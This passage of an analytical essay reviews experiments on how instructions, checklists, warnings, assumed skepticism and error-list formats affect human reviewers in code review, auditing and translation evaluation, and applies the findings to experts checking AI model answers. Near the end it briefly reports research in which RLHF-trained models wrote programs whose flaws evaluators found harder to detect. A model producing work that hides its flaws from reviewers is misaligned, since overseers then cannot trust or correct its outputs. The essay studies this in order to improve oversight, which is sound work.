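Of the 522 people who opened the study, 357 dropped out, and the researchers removed another 15 whose reviews they didn't trust. If people left on the welcome page, before they had seen any instruction, this does little harm to the comparison between groups. In an earlier study by the same team, 278 of 472 visitors got no further than that page. But developers who find security dull may have quit when they saw that the task was about security, or when they saw 22 questions, which would have left keener reviewers in those groups. Braz and colleagues don't give drop-out figures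 for each group, but they found no significant difference in experience between the groups.

The result for checklists is also weaker than the title *Less is More* suggests. With about 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a useful effect. For the weak scrambling, the estimates are compatible with the short checklist halving or quadrupling the odds of finding it. A few participants ignored their checklist or read it only after finishing the review, and 32 of the 76 who had one said that it helped. The experiment does show that an extra page of questions brought no gain comparable to the instruction's.

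### Telling reviewers that a flaw is there

The group's earlier experiment went further and told reviewers that the code was flawed. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) showed 146 people a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. The change had two versions, and both accepted user input without checking it properly. Eighty people saw the version that was open to SQL injection, a famous attack in which someone types database code into a form and the program runs it. The other 66 saw the one that accepted a negative number as an amount, which a user could exploit. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug that affected only an extreme case.

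Participants first reviewed the code without being told anything about security. They then answered questions about their security knowledge and read a definition of a vulnerability. Next they learned that the code contained a vulnerability, but not which kind. Those who thought they had missed it could look again.

| Flaw | Found in the first review | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
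| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 of the remaining 28 (46%) | 15 |
| Unchecked amount | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 of the remaining 52 (13%) | 45 |

The 2021 paper gives 18% for the 14 of 66, but the counts work out at 21%.

Nobody got a second look without the warning, so some of the 20 late finds may have come just from reading the code twice. That is the main weakness of the design, and the 2022 experiment avoided it by using separate groups. Another weakness is that the warning combined two parts of a flaw-seeking instruction, telling people to look for a vulnerability and to assume that one was there. The 2022 instruction made no claim that the code was flawed.

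The participants' explanations help to show whether the warning made them read better or lowered their threshold for reporting a problem. Most of those who found the SQL injection on the second look said they had needed a reminder to think about security, so the warning changed what they examined. But three said they had noticed the problem the first time and hadn't been sure it counted, so the warning lowered their threshold. These answers suggest that an instruction can work in both ways at once, with more of the effect coming from attention.

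The warning worked much better for SQL injection, the familiar flaw, than for the unchecked amount. SQL injection appears in textbooks and a well-known web comic, so developers who are thinking about security know what to look for. They have no such guide to the unchecked amount, and most of the people who missed it the first time missed it again after the warning. Eight participants explained that they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. Reviewers who are told that a flaw exists, but not what kind, may find some other fault and believe that they have finished. For an expert checking a model's answer, "there is an error in the dosage" is probably a more useful warning than "there is an error".

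### Checklists and reading methods

Researchers began comparing ways of reading code long before modern code review existed. In 1976 Michael Fagan described software inspection, a formal procedure in which several people study a document or a piece of code and then meet to discuss its faults. Later experiments mostly compared methods for the reading stage. In ad hoc reading, inspectors look for faults however they like. In checklist-based reading, they all work from the same list of questions. In defect-based reading, each inspector follows a procedure for finding a different class of fault. In perspective-based reading, each inspector reads as someone who will use the document, such as a tester or designer.

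Ad hoc reading is already flaw-seeking, since inspectors know their job is to find faults. These experiments therefore compare different ways of looking for flaws, and none has a group that only judged overall quality.

Checklists have a mixed record against ad hoc reading. According to *Less is More*, Lanubile and Visaggio found no significant difference in the number of defects that inspectors detected in software requirements, the documents that set out what a program must do, and neither did a team led by Adam Porter. Akinola and Osofisan found the two methods about equally efficient when students inspected code in a distributed setting.

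The exception is a study of undergraduates by Oladele and Adedayo, in which those with a checklist found more faults and made 50% fewer false complaints than those who read ad hoc. It is the only one of these comparisons for which Braz and colleagues mention false positives, and the result runs against the worry that a more pointed search produces more groundless objections. Inspectors with a checklist may drop complaints that match nothing on it. But a 50% fall could mean two false complaints instead of four, or twenty instead of forty, and the participants were students, so the study is better evidence that a checklist can reduce false alarms than that one usually does.

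Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, compared reading methods by inspectors' fault detection rates. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the comparison with professional developers. They criticize both ad hoc reading and checklists for leaving inspectors to rely on unsystematic techniques, a problem that a defect-based procedure is meant to solve.

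One conjecture is that the checklists performed weakly, both in the older studies and in 2022, because a list of familiar categories mostly tells reviewers to check what they would have checked anyway, whereas the security instruction directed them to something they would have skipped. The older results may not apply fully to present-day code review, because inspections in the 1990s were slower and more formal, and Braz and colleagues cite evidence that theories from that period don't transfer smoothly. Perspective-based reading is even harder to interpret because it changes both the reviewer's role and what the reviewer looks for, so a gain can't be attributed to either one alone.

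### What a narrow search costs

Reviewers who concentrate on one kind of flaw might miss others. The most useful experiment on this risk used earlier reviewers' comments, which reviewers can see in most code review tools, rather than instructions. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) suspected that a comment would steer people towards the kind of bug it mentioned and away from the rest.

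Eighty-five developers each reviewed one of two short programs. Each program had three bugs, two of one type and one of another. Half the reviewers saw a comment, supposedly from a colleague, that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. The experiment tested whether these reviewers would then find the other matching bug and whether they would miss the third.

In the first program, the comment was about a null value, an empty value that crashes the program when used. This one could come from another part of the program, and developers rarely check for that because they assume the other part has already done so. In the second program, the comment was about a corner case, an unusual input for which the program returns the wrong result, and developers normally look for those.

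| Comment was about | Bug still to be found | Saw the comment | Saw no comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null value | Same type | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Null value | Different type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Corner case | Same type | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Corner case | Different type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The comment about null values made reviewers about five times as likely to find the second null-value bug. Spadini and colleagues report twelve times, but that is again an odds ratio. The comment about corner cases made no significant difference, which agrees with the checklist results, since the reviewers were already looking for corner cases.

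Spadini and colleagues asked both groups to find as many defects as possible and to ignore style and design. Even so, only 2 of the 17 reviewers who saw no comment found the null value. The study had no group with a holistic instruction, so it doesn't show how much the general instruction to find defects helped, but it wasn't enough to make reviewers look for a kind of bug they usually ignore.

Spadini and colleagues found that reviewers who had seen a comment were not significantly worse than the others at finding the remaining type of bug, and concluded that comments act as helpful reminders. Their data support the first claim better than the second. In both programs, the reviewers who saw a comment found the other type less often. Overall, 27 of 43 found it with a comment (63%) and 30 of 42 without (71%). A difference of that size could easily arise by chance, but with so few reviewers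 the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 28 percentage points to a gain of about 11. The team argued that even with ten times as many participants the effect would be negligible. That seems fair for the second program, where the gap was 5 points, but less so for the first, where it was 16.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019), did find a drawback to changing the order in which reviewers read. Some developers read the tests for a program before the program itself. According to the 2020 paper, they found more defects in the tests than other reviewers did and as many in the program, but fewer maintainability issues, meaning features that would make the program hard to change later.

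The 2021 experiment on unchecked input offers weak evidence of the same thing. In the first review, 76 of the 146 participants reported the ordinary bug. In the second, after the warning about a vulnerability, nobody reported it for the first time. Some participants may have seen the bug, though, and thought it wasn't what the researchers wanted. Even so, an expert who leaves out a real error because the instructions asked about something else damages a reference label as much as one who never saw it.

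Whether a hint helps overall depends on the mix of flaws. Suppose the figures for the first program are right, so that a hint about one neglected type raises detection of that type by 50 points and lowers detection of everything else by 16. If all flaws are equally serious, the hint is worth giving as long as the other flaws are no more than about three times as common as the named type. If only one error in ten in a model's medical answers concerns a dose, telling reviewers to concentrate on doses would make them miss more errors than it helped them find, which would be worthwhile only if wrong doses were much more harmful than the rest. If the hint doesn't lower detection of other flaws at all, which is also consistent with the data, it is always worth giving.

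A developer can avoid much of this problem by not choosing a single target. Several reviewers can each look for a different class of error, as in defect-based reading, so that each covers what the others neglect. With only one expert, the order of the 2021 experiment is a reasonable model. Its participants first reviewed the code with no target, and about half of them caught the ordinary bug. They then went back to look for the vulnerability. For the answer about the child's ear infection, the expert would first read the whole text and record anything wrong, and only then be told to check every dose.

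## Telling reviewers what to assume: doubt and neutrality in auditing

In their warning, Braz and colleagues told developers both what to look for and what to assume about the code. Auditors have debated what to assume as a separate question, and their regulators have answered it in binding rules.

An auditor is an outside accountant who checks a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement (errors or fraud large enough to matter to investors). The company pays for the audit, and its managers supply most of the records and explanations the auditor uses, so the auditor has to decide how far to trust those managers. An expert reviewer must similarly decide how far to trust a model's answer that is well written and cites its sources.

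### What the standards require

Auditors must approach this decision with professional skepticism. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries adopt, defines this attitude as a questioning mind, alertness to signs of misstatement and a critical assessment of the evidence. The definition does not specify whether an auditor should start out trusting the client.

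The IAASB's revised fraud standard, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), requires auditors to keep in mind throughout the audit that a material fraud could exist. They must investigate if they come to believe that a document may not be authentic, or if people at the company give inconsistent answers. The standard applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

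The board also removed two passages that leaned towards trust. One told auditors to stay skeptical despite their past experience of the managers' honesty. The board's staff explain in the IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) that even mentioning this experience might have undermined the instruction. The other let auditors accept records as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. Removing it changes less than it seems to, because the same principle remains in ISA 200, the board's general standard.

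A new paragraph forbids auditors to design their fraud tests in a way that favours evidence supporting management or avoids evidence contradicting it. The rule guards against bias towards the client but not against bias in the other direction.

American rules for listed companies are more even-handed. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 1000* (2024) lists "Not assuming that management is honest or dishonest" as part of skepticism. Under the earlier *AS 1015*, the auditor "neither assumes that management is dishonest nor assumes unquestioned honesty", which left room for auditors to trust management as long as they questioned that trust. The new wording treats the two assumptions alike. A separate American body, the AICPA, approved a new fraud standard in August 2026, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Public Policy and Technical Alert* (2026). Auditors must follow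 it for periods ending on or after 15 December 2028.

### The case for each assumption

*Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (Quadackers, Groot and Wright, 2014) describes the two positions in the dispute. Under neutrality, auditors neither believe nor disbelieve management, while under presumptive doubt they assume some dishonesty unless the evidence indicates otherwise.

The argument for presumptive doubt starts with the fact that auditors are seldom the first to detect a fraud, and regulators complain that they doubt too little. The SEC's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* repeats the complaint that inspectors consistently find problems with auditors' professional care. Managers are also better placed than anyone else to falsify the records an auditor reads, so evidence that looks fine is less reassuring than it would be from a disinterested party. And since auditors have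 commercial reasons to believe their clients, they may still be too trusting when told to be neutral.

Regulators' complaints are one-sided evidence, though. Inspectors can trace a defective audit to too little skepticism, but an audit that wasted a month on needless doubt doesn't look defective.

Defenders of neutrality reply that most clients are honest and that auditors need their cooperation. An auditor who presumes dishonesty can also dismiss favorable evidence as easily as a trusting auditor dismisses unfavorable evidence. Presumptive doubt may also be bad for the auditors themselves. In a survey by Cohen and colleagues, described in a review of skepticism research published by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), auditors who tended toward presumptive doubt felt less suited to the job, trusted their firms less and were more inclined to leave. Neutral skeptics were more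 inclined to stay.

In 2020 the IAASB asked whether requiring a "suspicious mindset", a stronger version of professional skepticism, would help auditors detect fraud. IATA, the airlines' trade association, replied only to that question. The Hong Kong Institute of Certified Public Accountants objected in its *Institute's response to the IAASB discussion paper on fraud and going concern* that the term seemed to go far beyond professional skepticism. By February 2021 the board's leaders saw little support for the change, according to Tapestry Networks' (2021) record of their discussion with audit committee members.

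In signal detection theory, an assumption about the client is a starting estimate of how likely fraud is, and the formula for the best threshold already includes that estimate. Presumptive doubt raises the estimate, so auditors should object on weaker evidence, without becoming any better at telling fraud from honest accounts. They might become better if doubt led them to seek better evidence, for instance by writing to the bank themselves instead of relying on the client's copy of its letter.

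Neutrality is harder to translate, but it probably means that auditors should not substitute a belief about the managers' character for evidence. It can't sensibly mean even odds of fraud, because most companies are not committing fraud. Suppose that 2% are, and that an auditor finds a sign that is ten times as common in fraudulent companies as in honest ones. The chance of fraud is then 17%. An auditor who started from even odds would put it at 91%, and would be wrong about five times in six if they treated such companies as fraudulent.

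### More suspicion or better judgment

Most experiments on skepticism measure how suspicious auditors become. Few measure whether they were right to be.

Quadackers and colleagues tested which of the two attitudes better predicts auditors' judgments. They gave two questionnaires to 96 auditors, from seniors to partners, at one of the four largest firms in the Netherlands. The Hurtt scale measures a neutral kind of skepticism. The other questionnaire measures trust in people generally, and the team reversed its scores so that low trust counted as presumptive doubt. The auditors then judged cases in which the risk from the company's own controls was higher or lower. Low trust predicted skeptical judgments better than the Hurtt scale did, particularly in the higher-risk cases. Since auditing standards call for more skepticism when risk is higher, the team concluded that the results support presumptive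 doubt.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. According to IFAC's review, the skeptical judgments included how likely the auditors thought fraud was and how they assessed management's explanation. People who distrust others in general would almost inevitably score higher on these measures, whether or not their judgments were correct. The study also compared auditors with different temperaments rather than auditors given different instructions.

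The Hurtt scale may have done worse partly because its items are about very general habits. Nolder and Kadous, in *Grounding the professional skepticism construct in mindset and attitude theory*, quote one item, "I think that learning is exciting", and doubt that agreeing with it would predict what someone does in a particular audit.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Fraud risk assessments and auditors’ professional skepticism*, Payne and Ramsay (2005) led some professional auditors to expect a low risk of fraud and others a moderate or high risk, and gave a control group no information about the risk. They measured skepticism by how truthful the auditors thought the client was. The low-risk group was less skeptical than the control group, which was less skeptical than the group that expected a higher risk. Among senior auditors, however, a high-risk assessment made no difference compared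 with no assessment.

The low-risk result may be more useful for expert reviewers. A remark that a model "usually gets these right" could make them more trusting, even if nobody means it as an instruction. But Payne and Ramsay measured belief in the client, so we can't tell from their result whether the trusting auditors missed more or the doubting ones wrongly accused more people.

Two experiments in IFAC's review come closer to measuring performance. Carpenter and Reimers (2013) varied how strongly an audit partner, the senior person in charge, emphasised skepticism. When the emphasis was strong, audit managers identified fraud risk factors more effectively and efficiently, and chose more relevant tests. These results are better evidence of performance than a higher rating of suspicion, because choosing a relevant test requires more than doubt.

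In the other, Brazel and colleagues (2014) found that auditors were generally insensitive to a red flag (a sign of possible fraud). A prompt that helped them identify the flag worked only when the initial assessment of fraud risk was high. If that holds for other kinds of review, telling a pharmacist where to look may achieve little when she has also heard that the answers are nearly always right.

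Nolder and Kadous explain why so few studies settle the matter. Researchers commonly treat an auditor as more skeptical if she rates the risk of misstatement higher or demands more evidence, so an auditor who suspects everyone would score very well. Nolder and Kadous warn that schemes to make auditors demand more evidence could raise the cost of audits without improving them, and they acknowledge that auditors can be too skeptical. They propose measuring how openly and critically an auditor thinks about the evidence separately from how much risk and doubt she feels. This loosely resembles the distinction between sensitivity and threshold, although neither of their measures requires the researcher to know which accounts were fraudulent.

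### An experiment that counted false accusations

Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, knew which companies had later restated their results. They used recordings and transcripts of 2007 conference calls in which chief executives answered analysts' questions about those results. Five of the ten companies had restated them, and each restatement was either deemed fraudulent or followed by a regulator's investigation or a class-action lawsuit. The team matched these five with the other five on a score that predicts fraud from financial statements, so the statements alone were of little help in telling the two groups apart.

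Thirty-one auditors, with an average of 24 years' experience, each judged four companies. Most were current or retired partners or directors. The researchers told all of them that half the companies in the pool had committed fraud and that certain cues in a chief executive's speech can reveal deception. A random half also read that one such cue is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they say something they know is untrue. These auditors later had to rate how much of it the chief executive had felt, but nobody told them how to recognise it.

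The auditors decided whether fraud was likely at each company and marked every passage in the transcript that they considered a red flag. The team left out three judgments by auditors who already knew of trouble at the company. The values of d′ and c in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| | No instruction about dissonance | Instruction about dissonance |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent companies called fraudulent | 13 of 30 (43%) | 23 of 33 (70%) |
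| Honest companies called fraudulent | 5 of 29 (17%) | 8 of 29 (28%) |
| Accusations that were right | 13 of 18 (72%) | 23 of 31 (74%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Threshold, c | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Fraud-related sentences marked | 48 of 224 (21%) | 78 of 241 (32%) |
| Other sentences marked, in the same companies | 101 of 636 (16%) | 113 of 739 (15%) |
| Sensitivity to sentences, d′ | 0.21 | 0.57 |

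Hobson and colleagues conclude that the instruction let the auditors use an ability they already had. They stress that it significantly raised fraud detection, and that the rise in false accusations, from 17% to 28%, was not statistically significant. With 29 judgments in each group, though, only a very large rise would have been significant. They concede in a footnote that a bigger sample might have shown a real loss of accuracy on honest companies.

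The study's own tests can help show whether discrimination improved or only the threshold fell. A lower threshold alone would barely change overall accuracy across fraudulent and honest companies, whereas better discrimination would raise it. The instruction's effect on overall accuracy could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.54), and the difference between its effects on the two kinds of company was borderline (p = 0.05), which is roughly the pattern a lower threshold would produce. The estimated gain in d′, about 0.33, has a standard error of about 0.5, so there may also have been a real improvement that 31 auditors were too few to detect.

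The sentences auditors marked give more reason to think the instruction improved their ability to detect fraud. Coders who didn't know which auditors had received the instruction identified the chief executives' sentences that concerned the subject of the fraud. Instructed auditors marked more of these sentences than uninstructed auditors did, and no more of the others. They also wrote about 40% more in their notes on fraudulent companies, but almost exactly the same amount on honest ones. If they had only become more suspicious, they should have written more about both. However, the sentence analysis covers only the fraudulent companies, and the equivalent test of accuracy across both kinds of sentence gives p = 0.23.

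The uninstructed auditors accused 31% of the companies, although they knew that about half were fraudulent. The instructed group accused 50%, and its threshold was close to the best one for an even mix of fraudulent and honest companies, if missing a fraud is as bad as accusing an honest company. If each group's rates of accusing fraudulent and honest companies stayed the same in real audits where 2% of companies were fraudulent, the uninstructed auditors would accuse 18% of all companies and the instructed ones 28%, and about 95% of each group's accusations would be false.

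The instruction didn't tell anyone to presume dishonesty, either. It named a cue, so it belongs partly with the security instruction in the code-review experiments. It also seems to work only on people with expertise. Accounting students with internship experience detected 47% of the fraudulent companies with the instruction and 50% without it.

### Costly skepticism

Hobson and colleagues trace the uninstructed auditors' caution to experience. Auditors who suspect fraud have to do extra tests, which can exceed the budget and strain relations with the client. If they report a client's fraud, they lose that client about half the time. They can be penalized for missing a fraud but get little reward for finding one. Over the years, Hobson and colleagues argue, auditors learn to avoid false accusations above all and come to explain away red flags without realizing it.

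Joe Brazel and colleagues have studied the part supervisors play in this. They use the term "costly skepticism" for doubt that was reasonable when the auditor acted on it, but that cost time or money and uncovered no misstatement. Most red flags have innocent explanations, so much good auditing fits this description. An experiment the group published in 2016 suggests that supervisors give lower performance ratings to auditors who investigate a risk of fraud skeptically.

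An obvious remedy is to reward costly skepticism. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* describes three experiments in which Brazel, Justin Leiby and Tammie Schaefer tried this. In the first, 112 auditors with three to five years' experience reviewed a case containing a minor, moderate or severe red flag. The half who had first read that they had earned a reward for costly skepticism earlier on the job were less likely to act on the flag.

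Their answers to a questionnaire afterwards suggest this was because the reward surprised them, and they thought they had been lucky and did not want to take the risk again. The second experiment supports this explanation. Its 36 professional auditors reacted as the first group had, but its 52 graduate students were more likely to follow up a red flag after a reward. The students had not yet learned to expect punishment, so the reward didn't surprise them.

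In the third experiment, with 71 accounting students, half read that their supervisor consistently supported costly skepticism. This produced a larger increase in identifying and pursuing red flags. The result is encouraging, but the participants were students, and the professionals in the first two experiments had reacted in the opposite way to a single reward. Every case also contained a red flag, so the experiments don't show how often a supportive supervisor leads people to pursue false alarms.

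The experiments suggest that reviewers weigh a stated assumption against what their own experience has taught them to expect. The threshold formula uses the organisation's losses from a miss and a false alarm, but reviewers are likely to act on their own losses. If a developer marks down an expert each time a colleague overturns her objection, and never finds out about the flaws she lets through, following an instruction to "assume that the answer contains an error" is against her interests. Paying the pharmacist for an hour spent confirming that a dose was right would probably make her more skeptical than the instruction would, provided the developer did so every time.

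### Expecting few flaws or many

Experience has the same effect on people who search images for rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for a target among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same cases in a session where half the women had cancer, they missed 12%, although no patient's treatment depended on the second reading, which may have made them more willing to flag cases. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors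 in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe's group attributed the effect in laboratory searches to a change in the threshold for reporting a target, not in the ability to detect one. Several attempts to get searchers to adopt a better threshold failed, but short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback succeeded. So a reviewer told to "assume there is an error" may well stop believing it after thirty sound answers in a row.

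General warnings about false news are close to a pure instruction to doubt, since people are told to be suspicious but not of what. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton et al., 2020) found that such a warning reduced belief in false headlines, but also in true ones. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) found a similar problem with more elaborate training. It reanalysed five studies of games that teach players the tricks of people who spread misinformation, using ROC curves where earlier researchers had mostly compared average ratings before and after play. When the true and false items were comparable, players did not get better at telling them apart, but called more of both false. The auditors in Hobson's experiment did better, possibly because they had a skill for the instruction to draw on.

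### From clients to models

The IAASB distinguishes fraud from error by whether the act was intentional, and warns auditors that procedures that detect error may not detect fraud. By that definition, most flaws in model outputs are errors. The model that tripled a child's dose had nothing to gain from the parent's mistake, so presuming dishonesty would be odd.

But a flaw can be hard to see even when nobody has hidden it, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators found with programs that a model wrote after RLHF. A reviewer who looks for the usual signs of carelessness in such a program won't find them, just as an auditor wouldn't in accounts prepared with the auditor's habits in mind.

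Suspicion of evidence from the party under review is probably the part of auditing that carries over best to reviewing AI outputs. Under the IAASB's guidance, auditors may need to check managers' answers against information from elsewhere. Similarly, an expert reviewing the ear-infection answer would look up the dose in a reference work and ignore the model's citation until someone has opened it. The expert can do this without holding any view on whether the answer is wrong.

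The cue that helped Hobson's auditors was the unease a chief executive may show in their voice while lying. It has no obvious counterpart in a model's output, because false sentences can read as smoothly as true ones.

Some arguments for neutrality are weaker for models. Doubting a model does less harm than doubting a client, because a model won't take offence or move its business to another firm. But reviewers' time still costs money, and a false alarm still causes a correct answer to be marked wrong unless someone checks the objection first.

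Hobson and colleagues note that nobody has a precise estimate of how common fraudulent reporting is, which is partly why the auditing profession has to argue about what to assume. A developer, however, can estimate the share of flawed outputs by giving a random sample to several experts without a time limit. It can then tell reviewers the figure for this model and this kind of task, instead of telling them to assume at least one error, which would be false for most outputs of a good model. Since people tend to move their thresholds too little, an occasional practice batch with many known flaws and immediate feedback, like the one that worked for Wolfe's searchers, might help more than the number alone.

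## Asking for a list of errors or for one overall score

Developers also choose what a reviewer submits. A pharmacist who only has to score the ear-infection answer can stop at her first impression. If she has to list errors and give each one a location, a type and a severity, she must tie every objection to a specific part of the answer.

Asking for a list of errors adds work only when a reviewer has errors to report, because an empty list takes no more effort than a 7 out of 7. A list might make reviewers read more closely, but it might also lead them to pass over faults they don't think are worth recording. Studies of chatbot answers and machine translation offer some evidence for both effects.

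### What overall scores under-represent

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) compared error reports with overall scores for texts from 2023 models. Paid online workers judged 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group answered yes or no for each of ten error types, such as refusing a reasonable request, stating something false, or misrepresenting the material in the request ("inconsistency"). Another group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important. The team did not allow anyone to do both.

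The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. A refusal lowered it by about 0.95 points, poor formatting by 0.76, irrelevance by 0.60 and repetition by 0.53. A factual error lowered it by only 0.35 and an inconsistency by 0.21. The other four types had no measurable effect, but they were the rarest.

The people giving overall scores seem to have penalized obvious faults more than faults that take checking. Part of this difference may come from unreliable error marks, which make the link between errors and scores look weaker than it is. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the error markers agreed at 0.94 about refusals but only at 0.64 about factual errors. The design also can't show whether the scorers missed the false statements or noticed them and didn't much care.

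The reviewers who marked errors also gave an overall score after going through the ten types. For almost every type, their scores followed the errors more closely than the other group's did, and the team concluded that checking for errors had primed them. Some of this would have happened anyway, because the same people marked the errors and gave the scores, reading the same text. In a second experiment, their average score for each of five models was slightly higher than the other group's, by 0.02 to 0.11 points, so looking for errors first did not make them harsher overall.

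### Confident wording

That second experiment tested whether tone affects judgments of fact. The team secretly instructed the models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and collected new judgments of 1,500 texts. The three researchers also carefully checked 300 texts themselves for each error type, as a stand-in for expert review. The figures below exclude refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common.

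| Instruction to the model | Texts marked as factually wrong by paid workers | Texts marked as factually wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers counted the most factual errors in the assertive texts, but the workers reported the fewest in them, about a tenth as many. The instructions had told the workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

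The other group never judged facts separately, so any effect of tone on them could appear only in their overall scores. Assertiveness and quality ratings were positively correlated (0.68), and the cautious texts got the worst scores. Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could run either way, since better answers may also sound more confident.

Asking about each type of error therefore did little to keep a confident tone from swaying people. Workers can answer a yes-or-no question about factual errors from an overall impression, because they don't have to say where the error is. The team's attention checks suggest that some did. In these checks, workers saw a response that the same model had written to a different request. Such a response is off topic but no less true, yet workers were more likely to call it factually wrong and self-contradictory. The researchers suspect that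 people decided the response was bad and then assumed that it contained errors.

### Giving each error a price

Translation researchers use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of European research projects between 2012 and 2018. The reviewer highlights each error in the text and assigns it a category and a severity. In the best-known version, from Google's *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), professional translators marked up to five errors in each segment, usually one or a few sentences.

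A major error, which may confuse or mislead the reader, adds a penalty of 5 points. A minor error, which a reader would notice but not be misled by, adds 1 point, or 0.1 if it is a punctuation error. A neutral mark records the reviewer's personal preference and adds no penalty. A segment too garbled to analyse gets 25 points, the maximum. The team tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of translation systems with the ability to tell them apart.

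Suppose a German leaflet says "Geben Sie Ihrem Kind täglich 15 ml Sirup, verteilt auf drei Gaben" (give your child 15 ml of syrup a day, divided into three doses), and the translation reads "Give to your child 15 ml of syrup three times a day..", with two full stops.

| Highlighted text | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "three times a day" | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
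| "Give to your child" | Style: awkward | Minor | 1 |
| The second full stop | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 6.1 |

The segment's final score is the average of its reviewers' totals. If a second reviewer misses the dose but marks the other two errors, her total is 1.1. If a third marks the dose and the awkward opening, his total is 6. The average of the three totals is 4.4.

Suppose another translation gets the dose right but contains five awkward phrases, and all three reviewers mark every one. It scores 5. The translation that triples a child's dose gets the better score because one reviewer missed the error and five awkward phrases count as much as one dangerous instruction.

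The original MQM guidelines addressed this with a "critical" severity worth 100 points, compared with 10 for a major error and 1 for a minor one. Freitag's team dropped it because whether an error is critical depends on how people will use the translation. A developer who knows that parents will read the answers could restore that category.

### Professionals with and without a list

Freitag and colleagues applied the scheme to translations from the 2020 competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), 1,418 segments from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. They compared four sets of judgments. The first was the competition's own scores, which came from crowdworkers for Chinese to English and from a mix of researchers and translators for English to German. The team collected the other three, which were scores from 0 to 6 by crowdworkers, scores on the same scale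 by professional translators, and MQM error lists by other professionals. The table gives the rank of some of the translations under each method, out of ten except where noted.

| Translation | Competition score | Crowd, one score | Professionals, one score | Professionals, error list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into German, second human version | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Into German, human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
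| Into German, OPPO's system | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Into English, second human version | 9 of 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Into English, DiDi's system | 2 of 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Most of the change in the competition's ranking came from hiring professionals, who ranked the systems in much the same order whether they gave a score or a list of errors. The paper instead stresses how sharply the error lists revised the ranking. The last two columns are identical in this table and differ only slightly in the full results. The writers of the human paraphrase, for example, deliberately moved away from a literal translation. The competition's raters seem to have marked it down for this, while both groups of professionals recognised it as correct.

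The team argues that a list of errors is still better at separating systems of similar quality. It cites DiDi and Tencent, which professionals scored only 0.04 apart on the 0–6 scale but 0.29 apart with the error list, MQM (the figure is from the results table; the text gives 0.19). Because the scales differ, the gaps are easier to compare as a share of the distance between the best and worst machine systems. That share was 29% with one score and 35% with the list, so the list's advantage is smaller than the raw gaps suggest.

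The two formats agreed much less about individual segments. The correlation between the professionals' scores and their colleagues' MQM totals was about 0.5 for both languages. Someone ranking systems can average out such disagreements, but an expert setting a reference label for one answer can't. The study doesn't show how much of the disagreement was due to the format, because different people used each one and people using the same format also differed. The strictest MQM reviewer gave 45% more error points than the most lenient one for German and 79% more for Chinese, though the reviewers did not all read the same documents.

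### Faster lists and slower ones

MQM needs trained specialists, who can cost twice as much as ordinary translators. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a cheaper method, ESA. The reviewer highlights each error and marks it minor or major, without choosing a category, then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100. In a comparison on English-to-German translations, a typical reviewer took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 seconds with MQM. The two methods ranked the systems equally well when measured against an earlier, more careful MQM campaign.

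Agreement was poor with both MQM and ESA. When MQM reviewers went through the same documents again two months later, only about 30% of the errors overlapped with ones they had marked before. ESA did better on every measure of agreement but one, although the paper says it did better on all of them. The paper's table shows that when the same people repeated their reviews, rank correlation was higher for MQM (0.21 against 0.15), while ordinary correlation was higher for ESA (0.40 against 0.19). Between different reviewers, both correlations were higher for ESA, but the MQM figures there compare two campaigns that used different software.

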